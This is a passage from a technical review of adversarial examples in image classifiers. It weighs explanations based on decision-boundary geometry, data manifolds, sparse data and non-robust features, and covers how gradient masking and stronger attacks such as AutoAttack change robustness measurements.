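| 2nd | 63% | 5% | 55% | 18% |
| 3rd | 70% | 6% | 59% | 48% |
| 5th | 79% | 8% | 65% | 84% |
| 10th | 84% | 10% | 74% | 94% |

In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a change of length 0.25 reaches the boundary in the first direction for nearly every image and in the tenth for about 90% of images. On MNIST, a change of length 2 reaches it in the first direction for nearly every image, but in the tenth for only about 5%. For over 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. One likely reason is that most pixels in a digit are already at or near the limits of their range, which restricts the allowed changes.

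Paiton and colleagues consider the two datasets largely consistent, but this difference matters for the sparse-data explanation. MNIST has some exactly empty directions, while CIFAR-10 has none. If such directions were the main reason for close boundaries, MNIST would probably have many close directions too.

Fifty close directions are also hard to explain with a linear classifier. If the logits were linear in the input, nine flat boundaries would separate an image's class from the other nine. The directions perpendicular to these boundaries would span at most nine dimensions, and each step of an exact search would remove one of them. After at most nine steps, every remaining direction would run parallel to all the boundaries and would never reach one. The real search is not exact, and later directions may recover part of what earlier ones missed, but a boundary that is close in 50 directions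 almost certainly bends or folds.

Paiton and colleagues also checked the space between these directions by sampling 100 random combinations of them for each image. The average distance to the boundary grew smoothly with the number of directions, but less than proportionally. However, they counted only boundary points whose pixel values were all legal, which in the ordinary network could be as few as 40% of the samples. The excluded points are probably further away on average, so the boundary may look somewhat closer than it is.

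The number of directions isn't enough to determine whether they leave the data manifold. Fifty could fit among the 216 directions that account for 95% of CIFAR-10's variance or among the 2,856 that account for the remaining 5%.

### Curvature of the boundary and the role of training

The curvature of the boundary is separate from that of the loss. Paiton and colleagues define the boundary's curvature as positive where the boundary curves towards the image and negative where it curves away. They measured it on 50 images, using networks with smooth activations because a ReLU network's boundary is made of flat pieces and bends only where they meet.

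Every boundary point examined curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. In ordinary networks, the average curvature near an image tended to be negative, so the 50 close directions do not come from a single boundary that wraps evenly around the image. The boundary was more curved at points found by an attack than at points between two test images. It was also more curved along the attack directions than along random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and more distant, and flattened it most near the images.

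Paiton and colleagues compared the effects of training and architecture using a ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The two ordinary networks had nearly the same boundary distances. Of the two adversarially trained networks, the larger had a more distant boundary, but this difference was small compared with the difference between ordinary and adversarial training. Training method therefore mattered more for boundary distance than architecture or accuracy on clean images. The comparison covers only two related architectures, with one training run for each CIFAR-10 network. On MNIST, five runs with different random seeds gave similar results.

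Adversarial training normally minimises cross-entropy too, so the same loss can produce either a close boundary or a more distant one. Cross-entropy could still be partly responsible for close boundaries, because adversarial training also adds examples in the empty space around the training images. Measurements on finished networks show the position and shape of the boundary, but not what caused them. To find the cause, researchers have to change the loss, the optimiser or the data while keeping everything else the same.

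### How much of image space gets a confident label

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli study the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, rather than measuring outwards from photographs. An image belongs to this set if the network gives the class a probability above 90%. They sample the set by starting from uniform random noise and following the gradient that raises the probability until it passes 90%.

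They estimate the number of dimensions the samples occupy with the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one principal direction. Ten equal variances give a ratio of 10, while one variance of 1 and nine of 0.01 give about 1.2. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a class. A second method, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network's set and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, with a threshold of 80%, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs.

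Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network assigns high confidence to exponentially many images that no person would recognise. They propose that this causes adversarial examples, since a set that fills almost all of image space must come close to every image.

The participation ratio of 3,060 is slightly below that of uniform noise, which is exactly 3,072. If the search has to change the noise only slightly before the network becomes confident, the samples will still be nearly pure noise and will have almost the same ratio. The result therefore shows mainly that confident regions lie close to typical noise images. Strictly, the set of images classified with over 90% confidence has all 3,072 dimensions for any network with continuous outputs, because a small enough change to an image at 95% confidence leaves it above 90%. The set of images that people would call cats also has all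 3,072 dimensions, since a photograph of a cat with faint noise added is still recognisable.

### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues modelled the set as a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. If its centre and the starting image are both random points with values between 0 and 1, the average squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid is about

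(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance in directions the ellipsoid doesn't occupy, and it shrinks steadily as d grows. The second term is the remaining distance in the directions the ellipsoid does occupy.

They drew the radii at random between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19. For ten dimensions, the formula gives 510, almost the same as the 512 between two random points. For all 3,072 dimensions, the simulated squared distance was only about 50. (The formula gives 11 in that case, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

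A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7. In the network that Paiton and colleagues studied, the boundary was within 0.1 of about half the images, which is 70 times closer. Dimension alone also can't determine the distance, as Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge. When d equals D, the first term disappears and the distance depends entirely on R, so a full-dimensional set with small radii would be far from most images.

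### Eighteen networks of different robustness

The theory predicts that more robust networks should have confident sets with fewer dimensions, and Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust, and the squared distance from random noise to the confident set rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from photographs of other classes were slightly shorter and strongly correlated with those from noise. The same trends appeared on ImageNet.

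Samples from ordinary networks looked like noise, but in the most robust networks the samples for a few classes began to look like the right animal. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable and had participation ratios between 80 and 140.

But a network can become fairly robust without a large fall in dimension. One network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so its frog set was almost as spread out as that of a network with no robustness.

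The fixed threshold of 90% also complicates the correlation. Robust networks typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images a confidence of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. The threshold therefore requires a robust network to be more confident than it usually is on real photographs, which pushes the search further from its starting point. Multiplying a robust network's logits by a constant greater than 1 would enlarge its confident set without moving the boundary, as in Walter and colleagues' experiment. Some of the correlation may reflect differences in confidence rather than in the position of the boundary.

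### CLIP and the role of the loss

Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, which learns from captioned images instead of a fixed list of classes. CLIP turns an image and a text into two vectors and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. The researchers searched for images that scored at least 0.6 for captions such as "a photo of a cat". For small images of 3,072 values, the participation ratio was about 2,650. At CLIP's normal resolution of 150,528 values, it was over 135,000, compared with about 20 for photographs.

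A caption of random letters gave practically the same result as a meaningful one. This shows that CLIP can match noise-like images to any text, but also suggests that the participation ratio provides little information about what the model has learned about a particular concept. The threshold of 0.6 is also unusually strict. Real photographs score only about 0.3 for a simple caption and random noise about 0.25, so few if any ordinary photographs score above the threshold.

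CLIP has the same geometry as standard classifiers, although it is trained to match each image in a batch to the right caption and each caption to the right image. Fixed class labels are therefore not necessary for this geometry. Cross-entropy might still be, because the original CLIP model learned its task by minimising cross-entropy over the batch. The vulnerable networks that Sutton and colleagues trained with squared error are better evidence on whether cross-entropy is necessary.

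## Measurements of where the fragile inputs lie

Paiton and colleagues found the boundary close to CIFAR-10 images in fifty directions, but their measurements don't show whether those directions leave the data manifold. If the sparse-data explanation is right, most of them do, or they at least lead into regions with few training points. To test this, researchers need to know where the manifold is or how densely the data fill each region. For photographs, they have to estimate both.

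### Attacks that leave the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset called FONTS so that they would know its manifold exactly. Each image shows a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 typefaces, and a program shifts, shears, rescales and rotates the letter. Six numbers describe the transformation, so the possible images of a given letter and typeface form a six-dimensional manifold in a 784-dimensional space. After attacking a network, they searched this manifold for the image closest to each adversarial example.

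The closest image was almost always the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation. They got the same result on EMNIST, a large set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space that its 50 nearest neighbours span. They concluded that adversarial examples leave the manifold almost perpendicularly.

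Nearly any perturbation would give this result, as with the angles that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured. A random perturbation would move an input off the FONTS surface by about 99.6% of the perturbation's length, and off a 50-dimensional surface by about 97%. These measurements show that the attacks leave the manifold, but not that they do so more than random perturbations would.

Stutz and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument that if training makes the loss constant along the manifold, the gradient of the loss must be perpendicular to the manifold. This requires the loss to be exactly constant, but a real loss is only nearly constant. In the two-dimensional example with the slanted boundary, multiplying every logit by ten makes the loss at (1, 0) almost zero, and it hardly changes along the axis that the data lie on. The gradient still points at 53° to that axis, because growing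 confidence shrinks both of its components by the same factor.

### Errors on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues attacked within the manifold by changing the numbers that generate an image instead of its pixels. On FONTS, these numbers were the transformation's parameters. On real datasets, they trained a generative model for each class, which turns ten numbers into an image of that class, and searched for small changes to those numbers that made the network misclassify the image. They used a separate model for each class to try to keep the true label unchanged.

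These attacks existed but were harder to find. Some removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, whereas ordinary attacks looked like noise and changed the pixels less.

As the training set grew from 250 images to 40,000, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. On-manifold adversarial examples therefore behave like test errors found by a search. The link between test error and on-manifold attack success was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, perhaps because the generated images didn't resemble real test errors closely enough.

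The ordinary attacks could change each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough that the success rate might have stayed high whatever the training set. However, on photographs of faces, the average change needed also hardly depended on the amount of data. This fits the sparse-data explanation, since more images from the manifold add little information about directions perpendicular to it. It also fits any other explanation in which sample size doesn't matter.

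*NatADiff* (2025) supports the comparison with test errors. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make realistic images that fool a ResNet-50. Natural test errors are thought to arise when a network relies on context that belongs to another class, and the generated images contain such context. In plots of image features for 12 pairs of classes, the fooling images clustered between the clean images of the true class and those of the target class. Plots like these can distort distances, so "between" is only approximate.

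### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* explains how training might bring the boundary so close to the images. In its example, images of two classes lie in a chessboard pattern on a horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space, and an untrained network has a randomly placed boundary. Wherever the boundary passes above or below the sheet, one class is on the wrong side, and correcting those images pulls the boundary toward the sheet. In this "clinging" phase, the boundary comes close to the whole sheet. In a slower "dimpling" phase, it bends slightly below the images of one class and slightly above those of the other.

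Shallow dimples are enough if the logit changes steeply in the vertical direction, but this steepness also lets an attacker change the prediction with a tiny vertical step.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel observed both phases in a small network trained on synthetic data. They also tracked a ResNet-50 during training on CIFAR-10. The average distance from test images to the boundary was small even before training, dropped further in the first few passes through the data, and then fluctuated without falling further overall.

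Their account assumes that correctly classified images have no effect on training, which isn't true of cross-entropy early on. An untrained network gives every image a probability near 0.5, so correctly classified images pull on the boundary almost as hard as misclassified ones, in the opposite direction. The boundary should still approach the sheet, because until the network can tell the classes apart, every image is in effect evenly split between them. Bao and colleagues showed that cross-entropy and squared error both favour placing such inputs on the boundary, so this clinging would not be specific to cross-entropy.

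To measure distances on real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from that code. They changed each number in the code slightly to get a set of directions along the manifold. They then ran PGD three times, once without restrictions, once using only these directions and once using only directions perpendicular to them.

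| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dimensions of the approximated manifold | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Length of unrestricted attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Length of off-manifold attack | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Length of on-manifold attack | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
| On-manifold length ÷ unrestricted length | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Same ratio for a randomly oriented flat boundary | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

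On-manifold attacks had to go about four to six times as far as unrestricted ones. This seems to support the model, but restricting an attack to fewer dimensions could by itself produce ratios this large. If a flat boundary is oriented at random, an attacker restricted to k of n dimensions has to go about √(n/k) times as far as an unrestricted one (last row). The measured ratios are close to this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and well below it on MNIST.

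The unrestricted attacks followed the same pattern. On MNIST and ImageNet, a larger share of the perturbation lay along the approximated manifold than expected for a random vector. The share was smaller than expected only on CIFAR-10. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier is enough to classify it.

Per dimension, then, the networks were about as sensitive to off-manifold changes as to on-manifold ones. This is a fault, because a boundary perpendicular to the manifold would make the networks insensitive to off-manifold changes. But it doesn't require a boundary that stays close to the manifold, since random starting weights that training never removed could have a similar effect.

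The approximation is also coarse. The average distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction was 7.88, about 26 times the length of a successful attack. The reported mean squared error implies a distance of only about 0.55, but even that is longer than the attack. So the "on-manifold" directions are the ones in which the autoencoder's output varies near an imperfect copy of the image.

The manifolds do seem to capture some real structure in the images. Attacks restricted to them turned a plane into a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings, while off-manifold attacks looked like noise. The model could also explain why attacks on adversarially trained networks tend to resemble the target class. In this model, adversarial training deepens the dimples, which lengthens the off-manifold route to the boundary and makes the on-manifold part of the attack relatively more useful.

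### Estimating how likely an image is

Researchers can also estimate the density of the data directly. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images. This network assigns a probability to each pixel value given the pixels before it, and the product of these probabilities is the image's probability. The paper then ranked each new image among the training images by probability. If the new images come from the same distribution as the training images, every rank should be equally common.

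Clean test images came close to this pattern. Adversarial images, with pixel values changed by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, were concentrated at the low end. This concentration was strongest for attacks that make large changes and weaker for attacks that search for the smallest change that works.

Random noise of the same size also moved images to the low end but hardly affected the network's accuracy, so an image can be very unlikely without being misclassified. The measure is sensitive because small differences add up over 3,072 pixel values. Making each value a hundredth of a bit less likely makes the whole image about two billion times less likely. Song and colleagues attribute the network's tolerance of noise to a bias that many networks share, so density alone doesn't explain the errors.

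Their defence, PixelDefend, changes each pixel to the most probable value within a small range of the original before the image is classified. It raised accuracy against the strongest attack they tried from 32% to 70%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then attacked the defence and the classifier together. They ran the defence as usual but calculated gradients using a simpler, differentiable substitute for it. Accuracy fell to 9%, so moving an image towards higher estimated probability often doesn't restore the correct classification.

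They also studied Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST image with a similar one from an image generator. They found adversarial examples that the generator could produce, so even a perfect replacement step would leave them unchanged. The learned manifold therefore contains adversarial examples close to real images. Whether this also holds for the true manifold depends on how well the generator matches it.

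Defeating a detector doesn't prove that adversarial examples lie in dense regions, either. Gilmer and colleagues' attack on the spheres left the true probability of the input unchanged. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* points out that a classifier built from a density model of each class could still detect such an attack, although some had concluded that nothing could. If the attack lowers the estimated likelihood under the correct class without raising it under another, the total estimated likelihood falls, which reveals the attack.

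### Local intrinsic dimension

Another approach is to look at how the distances to nearby data points are spread out. In an m-dimensional region that the data fill evenly, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by 2^m. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used this to estimate a dimension around each input. If r₁, …, r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

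LID = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ/r_k) ]

Suppose an input's four nearest neighbours lie on a line through it, all on the same side, at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The estimated dimension is 1.7. If the input moves 4 units away from the line at a right angle, the distances become 4.1, 4.5, 5 and 5.7, and the estimate rises to 5.9. Moving away from the data makes the distances more similar, which raises the estimate even though the data haven't changed.

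Ma and colleagues calculated the estimate at every layer of a network, using 100 clean images at a time, and trained a simple detector on the results. They scored the detector by the chance that it ranks a random adversarial image above a random clean or noisy one, so guessing would score 50%. On CIFAR-10, it scored 98.9% against a strong attack that minimises the size of the change, while a density-based detector scored 91.4%.

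But on CIFAR-10 the estimates distinguished adversarial images from clean ones only in the network's last few layers, and most clearly in the final probabilities. They didn't distinguish them in pixel space, so the result describes how the network represents the images and gives no direct evidence about where they lie relative to the data.

The high score also has a simpler possible explanation. The attack stopped just past the decision boundary, where two classes have almost equal probability. Clean images usually get one probability near 1, so a detector that uses the final probabilities can easily flag a near tie. If the detector relied on this difference, it should fail when the attack continues until the model assigns high probability to a wrong class.

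Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that the local intrinsic dimensionality detector missed high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about it. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured how detection declined as they required a larger logit gap in favour of the wrong class. They retrained the detector for each setting, so it was always tested on the kind of attack it had been trained on.

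| Required logit gap for the wrong class | Detected, CIFAR-10 | Detected, MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89% | 59% |
| 10 | 65% | 54% |
| 20 | 43% | 37% |
| 40 | 40% | 49% |

Training on a mixture of all the settings made detection worse, and the detection rate on CIFAR-10 dropped to about 45% even for a gap of 0. Examples made for another network were also hard to detect. With one attack on MNIST, they fooled the target network 98% of the time, yet the detector caught only 31%.

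*GeoDetect* (2026) found a related pattern in CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. CLIP's representations of adversarial images had unusually large components in directions that its representations of clean images rarely use. This agrees with the off-manifold account, but the evidence again concerns the model's internal representations. A small change in pixels could make an image's representation unusual without making the image itself unusual.

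### Sparse regions on the manifold

A natural image can also have few training images near it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, tested whether such images are easier to attack. They used the adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry and colleagues and trained a similar one on Fashion-MNIST. For each test image, they calculated the average distance to the five nearest training images, using features from a late layer of a network.

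Attacks succeeded more often on images further from the training data. The trend was clearest on CIFAR-10, and it held whether the features used to measure distance came from an adversarially trained network or an ordinary one. Using up to 1,000 neighbours instead of five made little difference.

The correlation doesn't show that distance causes the weakness. An image with unusual features may also be hard to classify, so its logit gap could be small before the attack starts. Zhang and colleagues excluded misclassified images but didn't compare images of equal confidence. Their comparison of whole datasets is weaker evidence because the allowed changes differed between datasets. The estimated divergence between the CIFAR-10 training and test images was also four times as large with one network's features as with the other's.

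In their other experiment, they reduced the contrast of each test image, and sometimes brightened it slightly, before attacking it. The MNIST network still classified the altered digits with at least 98% accuracy, but it lost almost all its resistance to attack.

The size of the effect depends particularly on how bright the attacker can make the background. The background of an MNIST digit is black, with pixel value 0. Adversarial training allowed changes of up to 0.30, so the network learned to handle background pixels of up to 0.30. Reducing the contrast turns black into dark grey, and an attacker who starts from dark grey can make the background brighter than it ever was in training. The table orders some of the published results by the brightest background the attacker could reach.

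| Background before the attack | Allowed change | Brightest reachable background | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.2% |
| 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 93.7% |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 99.6% |

Across all 13 combinations that Zhang and colleagues tried on this network, the success rate never falls as the reachable brightness rises. The network seems to lose its robustness just outside the range of pixel values that training covered, which is good evidence for a version of the sparse-data explanation.

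Zhang and colleagues' distance measure, which is based on features, placed the altered digits hardly any further from the training images than the originals. It therefore missed the gap that made the network fail, and they acknowledge that it cannot reliably detect the altered images.

The weakness also appeared outside adversarial training. The attack success rate against a network with provable robustness on its training images rose from 2% on MNIST to 86% after a similar alteration. However, all these networks were somewhat robust to begin with. An ordinary network is fragile even near typical images, and a shortage of similar training images doesn't explain that fragility.

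### Features that predict the class

The main rival explanation is that adversarial perturbations are meaningful. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the class of new images but that a small change can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but training a network for accuracy encourages it to use them.

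Their best-known experiment is easiest to follow with two classes, cats and dogs:

1. Train a network on ordinary images.
2. Alter each training image slightly so that this network assigns it to the other class.
3. Give each altered image its new, visually wrong label. Every picture that looks like a cat now has the label "dog", and the reverse.
4. Train a new network on these images alone.

The new network classified ordinary test images fairly well. It labelled many of the cats as cats, although none of the training images with that label looked like a cat. It must have learned from the perturbations. If these were arbitrary noise in directions in which real images don't vary, the network should have learned nothing about real images from them.

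In the two-dimensional example, class A is at (1, 0) and class B is at (−1, 0). A purely off-manifold attack moves A's point to (1, −d) and labels it B, and moves B's point to (−1, d) and labels it A. A linear classifier with no bias, trained from zero weights on the moved points with their new labels, learns weights proportional to (−1, d). It misclassifies both original points, however large d is.

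If the attack is aimed at the slanted boundary instead, it moves A's point to (1 − 0.6d, −0.8d). The new weights are proportional to (0.6d − 1, 0.8d), which classify the original points correctly only if d is above 1.67. For a linear classifier, training on the relabelled data therefore gives correct results on the original data only if the perturbation is larger than the original content along a direction in which real data vary.

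Networks aren't linear, and the dimpled manifold model offers another explanation. Suppose the first network's boundary runs a distance ε below the cats and ε above the dogs. The attack moves the cats down and the dogs up, each by 2ε. If the second network's boundary lies ε from the moved images, on the side of the originals, it coincides with the first boundary and classifies the originals correctly.

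But a flat boundary along the original manifold would also separate the moved images. It would need no dimples and would be 2ε from each moved image instead of ε, while the original images would lie exactly on it. The model doesn't explain why training would produce the more complicated boundary with the narrower margin.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel regard the two accounts as complementary and suggest that non-robust features are the off-manifold directions. This can be only partly right, because a feature that predicts the class of new images has to vary among real images. It could lie in a direction in which the data vary slightly, but not in one in which they don't vary at all. The relabelling experiment is therefore strong evidence against the strict off-manifold account but compatible with accounts based on low-variance directions, such as Tanay and Griffin's.

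The experiment doesn't show that all adversarial perturbations are useful features. An attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane may make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Traces like this could teach the second network even if the rest of the perturbation is meaningless. Ilyas and colleagues accept in *Discussion and Author Responses* that some adversarial examples may rely on features that don't help classify natural images, and that a network trained on such examples would not generalise.

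Ilyas and colleagues had also built a modified training set on which ordinary training produced a more robust network. In the same reply, they argue that this result refutes any claim that one part of standard training leads to adversarial examples on every dataset. The argument applies to cross-entropy too, but it does not rule out Nar and colleagues' view that the loss and the shape of the data are jointly responsible.

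### Transfer between networks

Networks often misclassify adversarial examples made for other networks, and any account of where these examples lie should explain this transfer. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to networks learning the same non-robust features from similar data. Song and colleagues suggested instead that all networks are poorly trained in the same low-density regions, so they are all likely to misclassify an image pushed into one. They didn't test this, and one of their own results counts against the simplest form of the idea, because adding random noise produced equally unlikely images that the network didn't misclassify. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel list transfer as the main problem their model leaves open.

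*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that an attack that drifts off the manifold starts to exploit quirks that other networks don't share with the one it was designed for. Its method pulls the perturbed image back towards the manifold during the attack, using anything from simple rescaling to an image generator, while keeping the change within the same limit.

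How far an example goes past the boundary also affects whether it transfers to other networks. In Lu and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a second network was still 98.9% accurate on examples that barely fooled the network they were made for. Its accuracy fell to 5.2% when they required a logit gap of 40 in favor of the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the same requirement reduced accuracy only from 96.3% to 84.5%. Any test of whether low density helps transfer would need to hold this gap constant, because an attack that pushes further past the boundary will often also produce a less likely image.

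### Tokens that training hardly touches

Language models give a clearer example of inputs that training leaves undetermined. These models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a list fixed before training. Some tokens almost never occur in the training text, and Land and Bartolo (2024) found that their representations remain poorly trained.

This follows from the gradient of cross-entropy. A token's input vector changes only when that token appears in the training text. If the token never appears, its vector keeps its random starting value, like the frozen weights in Melamed and colleagues' proof, except for any shrinkage from regularisation. At the output, the loss lowers the token's logit whenever another token is correct, so the model learns that the token is unlikely but learns nothing about its meaning.

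This supports the second link of the sparse-data explanation, that training leaves the model's behavior undetermined where there are no data. It does not support the third link, that the boundary ends up close to ordinary inputs, because a rare token is a different input that someone has to type, whereas an adversarial image is almost identical to one the network classifies correctly.

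## Experiments that change the loss or the optimiser

If cross-entropy causes fragile boundaries, training the same network with another loss should make it harder to fool. Several groups have reported large gains from doing this, but most of the gains that other researchers re-tested vanished under stronger attacks. The PGD attack normally follows the gradient of cross-entropy, and some ways of training make that gradient useless to the attack without moving the boundary.

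### How an attack loses its gradient

For an input x with correct class y, the gradient of cross-entropy is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i · ∇ₓz_i

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Following the first term lowers the correct logit, and following the others raises the wrong ones. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so a small gradient is no obstacle in itself, but rounding is. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y becomes exactly 1 once the correct logit leads by about 17, and the first term disappears. The attack can still raise the wrong logits, but it no longer tries to lower the correct one. At a lead of about 100, the probabilities of the wrong classes round to zero as well, and the attack has nothing left to follow.

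Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so PGD rarely succeeded. They then divided all the logits by a constant, a check that takes a few minutes and changes no prediction. This restored the gradient and showed that the network was much less robust than it had appeared.

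A cross-entropy attack can also miss errors that another attack finds when the network isn't especially confident. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, attacked adversarially trained networks with pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. On CIFAR-10, one network kept 70.28% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack and 67.29% under a targeted attack on logit differences. The figures were 44.06% and 38.81% on CIFAR-100, and 37.43% and 31.28% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A likely reason is that the cross-entropy gradient raises all the wrong logits in proportion to their probabilities, whereas an error requires only one of them to exceed the correct logit.

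### Logit differences and AutoAttack

The obvious remedy is to attack the logits directly. The Carlini–Wagner loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, so it is positive exactly when the network makes an error, and its slope doesn't fade as confidence grows. It does still depend on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein removed that dependence by dividing by another logit difference:

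−(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If the logits are 10 for the correct class and 6 and 2 for the next two, the value is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change this value, but it would make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero.

Croce and Hein also automated PGD's step size, since a badly chosen step size can also make an attack fail. Their version starts with large steps. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stalled. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far.

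AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two use the automated PGD, one with cross-entropy and the other with a targeted form of the new loss. The targeted attack tries nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, so it needs no gradient.

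The table shows why one attack is not enough. It gives the accuracy (%) of three CIFAR-10 networks: one by Mądry and colleagues, the one by Atzmon and colleagues, and one by Xiao and colleagues. The allowed change was 8/255 for the first and a nearly identical 0.031 for the others.

| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | Targeted logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
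| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

For the first network, the gradient attacks give nearly the same results and random search does worse, as expected, since it uses less information. When random search beats a gradient attack, as in the other two rows, the gradient is probably misleading.

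Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks. The measured robust accuracy was below the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. Used alone, the cross-entropy attack overstated robust accuracy by as much as 89 points, and the targeted logit-ratio attack by less than 12.

### Differential training

Nar and colleagues proposed training on differences between points of opposite classes instead of on single points. Their theorem covers a linear classifier trained with a logistic loss on these differences. When they applied the same loss to the last-layer features of a neural network, it did not produce a wide margin in the input space. They suggest that the earlier layers can stretch the input so strongly that a wide margin between features corresponds to a narrow one between images.

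The version that worked uses squared error. If a_i is the network's score for plane i and b_j its score for horse j, the loss adds up (a_i − b_j − 1)² over pairs. A four-layer convolutional network trained on the planes and horses in CIFAR-10 fitted the training images perfectly with either cross-entropy or this loss. Its accuracy on clean test images was 93.65% with cross-entropy and 94.65% with this loss.

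Nar and colleagues published their results as curves, which show that PGD fooled the cross-entropy network with small changes to the images. PGD failed on most images against the other network unless the changes were large, and it did about equally badly on training and test images. The other network also remained far more accurate than the cross-entropy network under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

Their experiment changed two things at once, the pairing and the shape of the loss. A short calculation suggests that the shape mattered more. Averaged over all pairs, the loss equals

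(ā − b̄ − 1)² + Var(a) + Var(b)

where ā and b̄ are the average scores of the two classes. Now take ordinary squared error on single images, with targets of ½ for planes and −½ for horses, equal weight for the two classes and the best possible bias. Summed over the classes, it comes to

½(ā − b̄ − 1)² + Var(a) + Var(b)

The two losses differ only in the weight of the first term, and both reach zero for the same networks. Differential training in this form is therefore close to plain squared error, which is hard to reconcile with Nar and colleagues' remark that other well-known losses would probably fail too.

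The PGD evidence for their robust network is stronger than usual. With only two classes, the cross-entropy gradient always points along the gradient of the logit gap, so the attack isn't split among several wrong classes. The two scores also differ by only about 1, far too little for the gradient to round to zero. But gradient attacks can fail for other reasons, and the authors tried no gradient-free attack. The result also comes from a single pair of classes that look quite different.

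### Squared error on ten and a hundred classes

Hu and colleagues tested squared error more thoroughly and proved that it leaves a margin in one setting. The two classes must be a fixed distance apart, all inputs must have length 1, and the network must have a single hidden layer so wide that its weights barely move during training. With high probability, the trained network then makes no errors, and its boundary stays at least a distance C > 0 from every possible input of either class.

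This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because any continuous classifier that labels two closed, bounded sets without error has a decision boundary at some positive distance from both. The theorem adds that C doesn't shrink towards zero as the training set grows. It doesn't give a value for C or show that cross-entropy would do worse.

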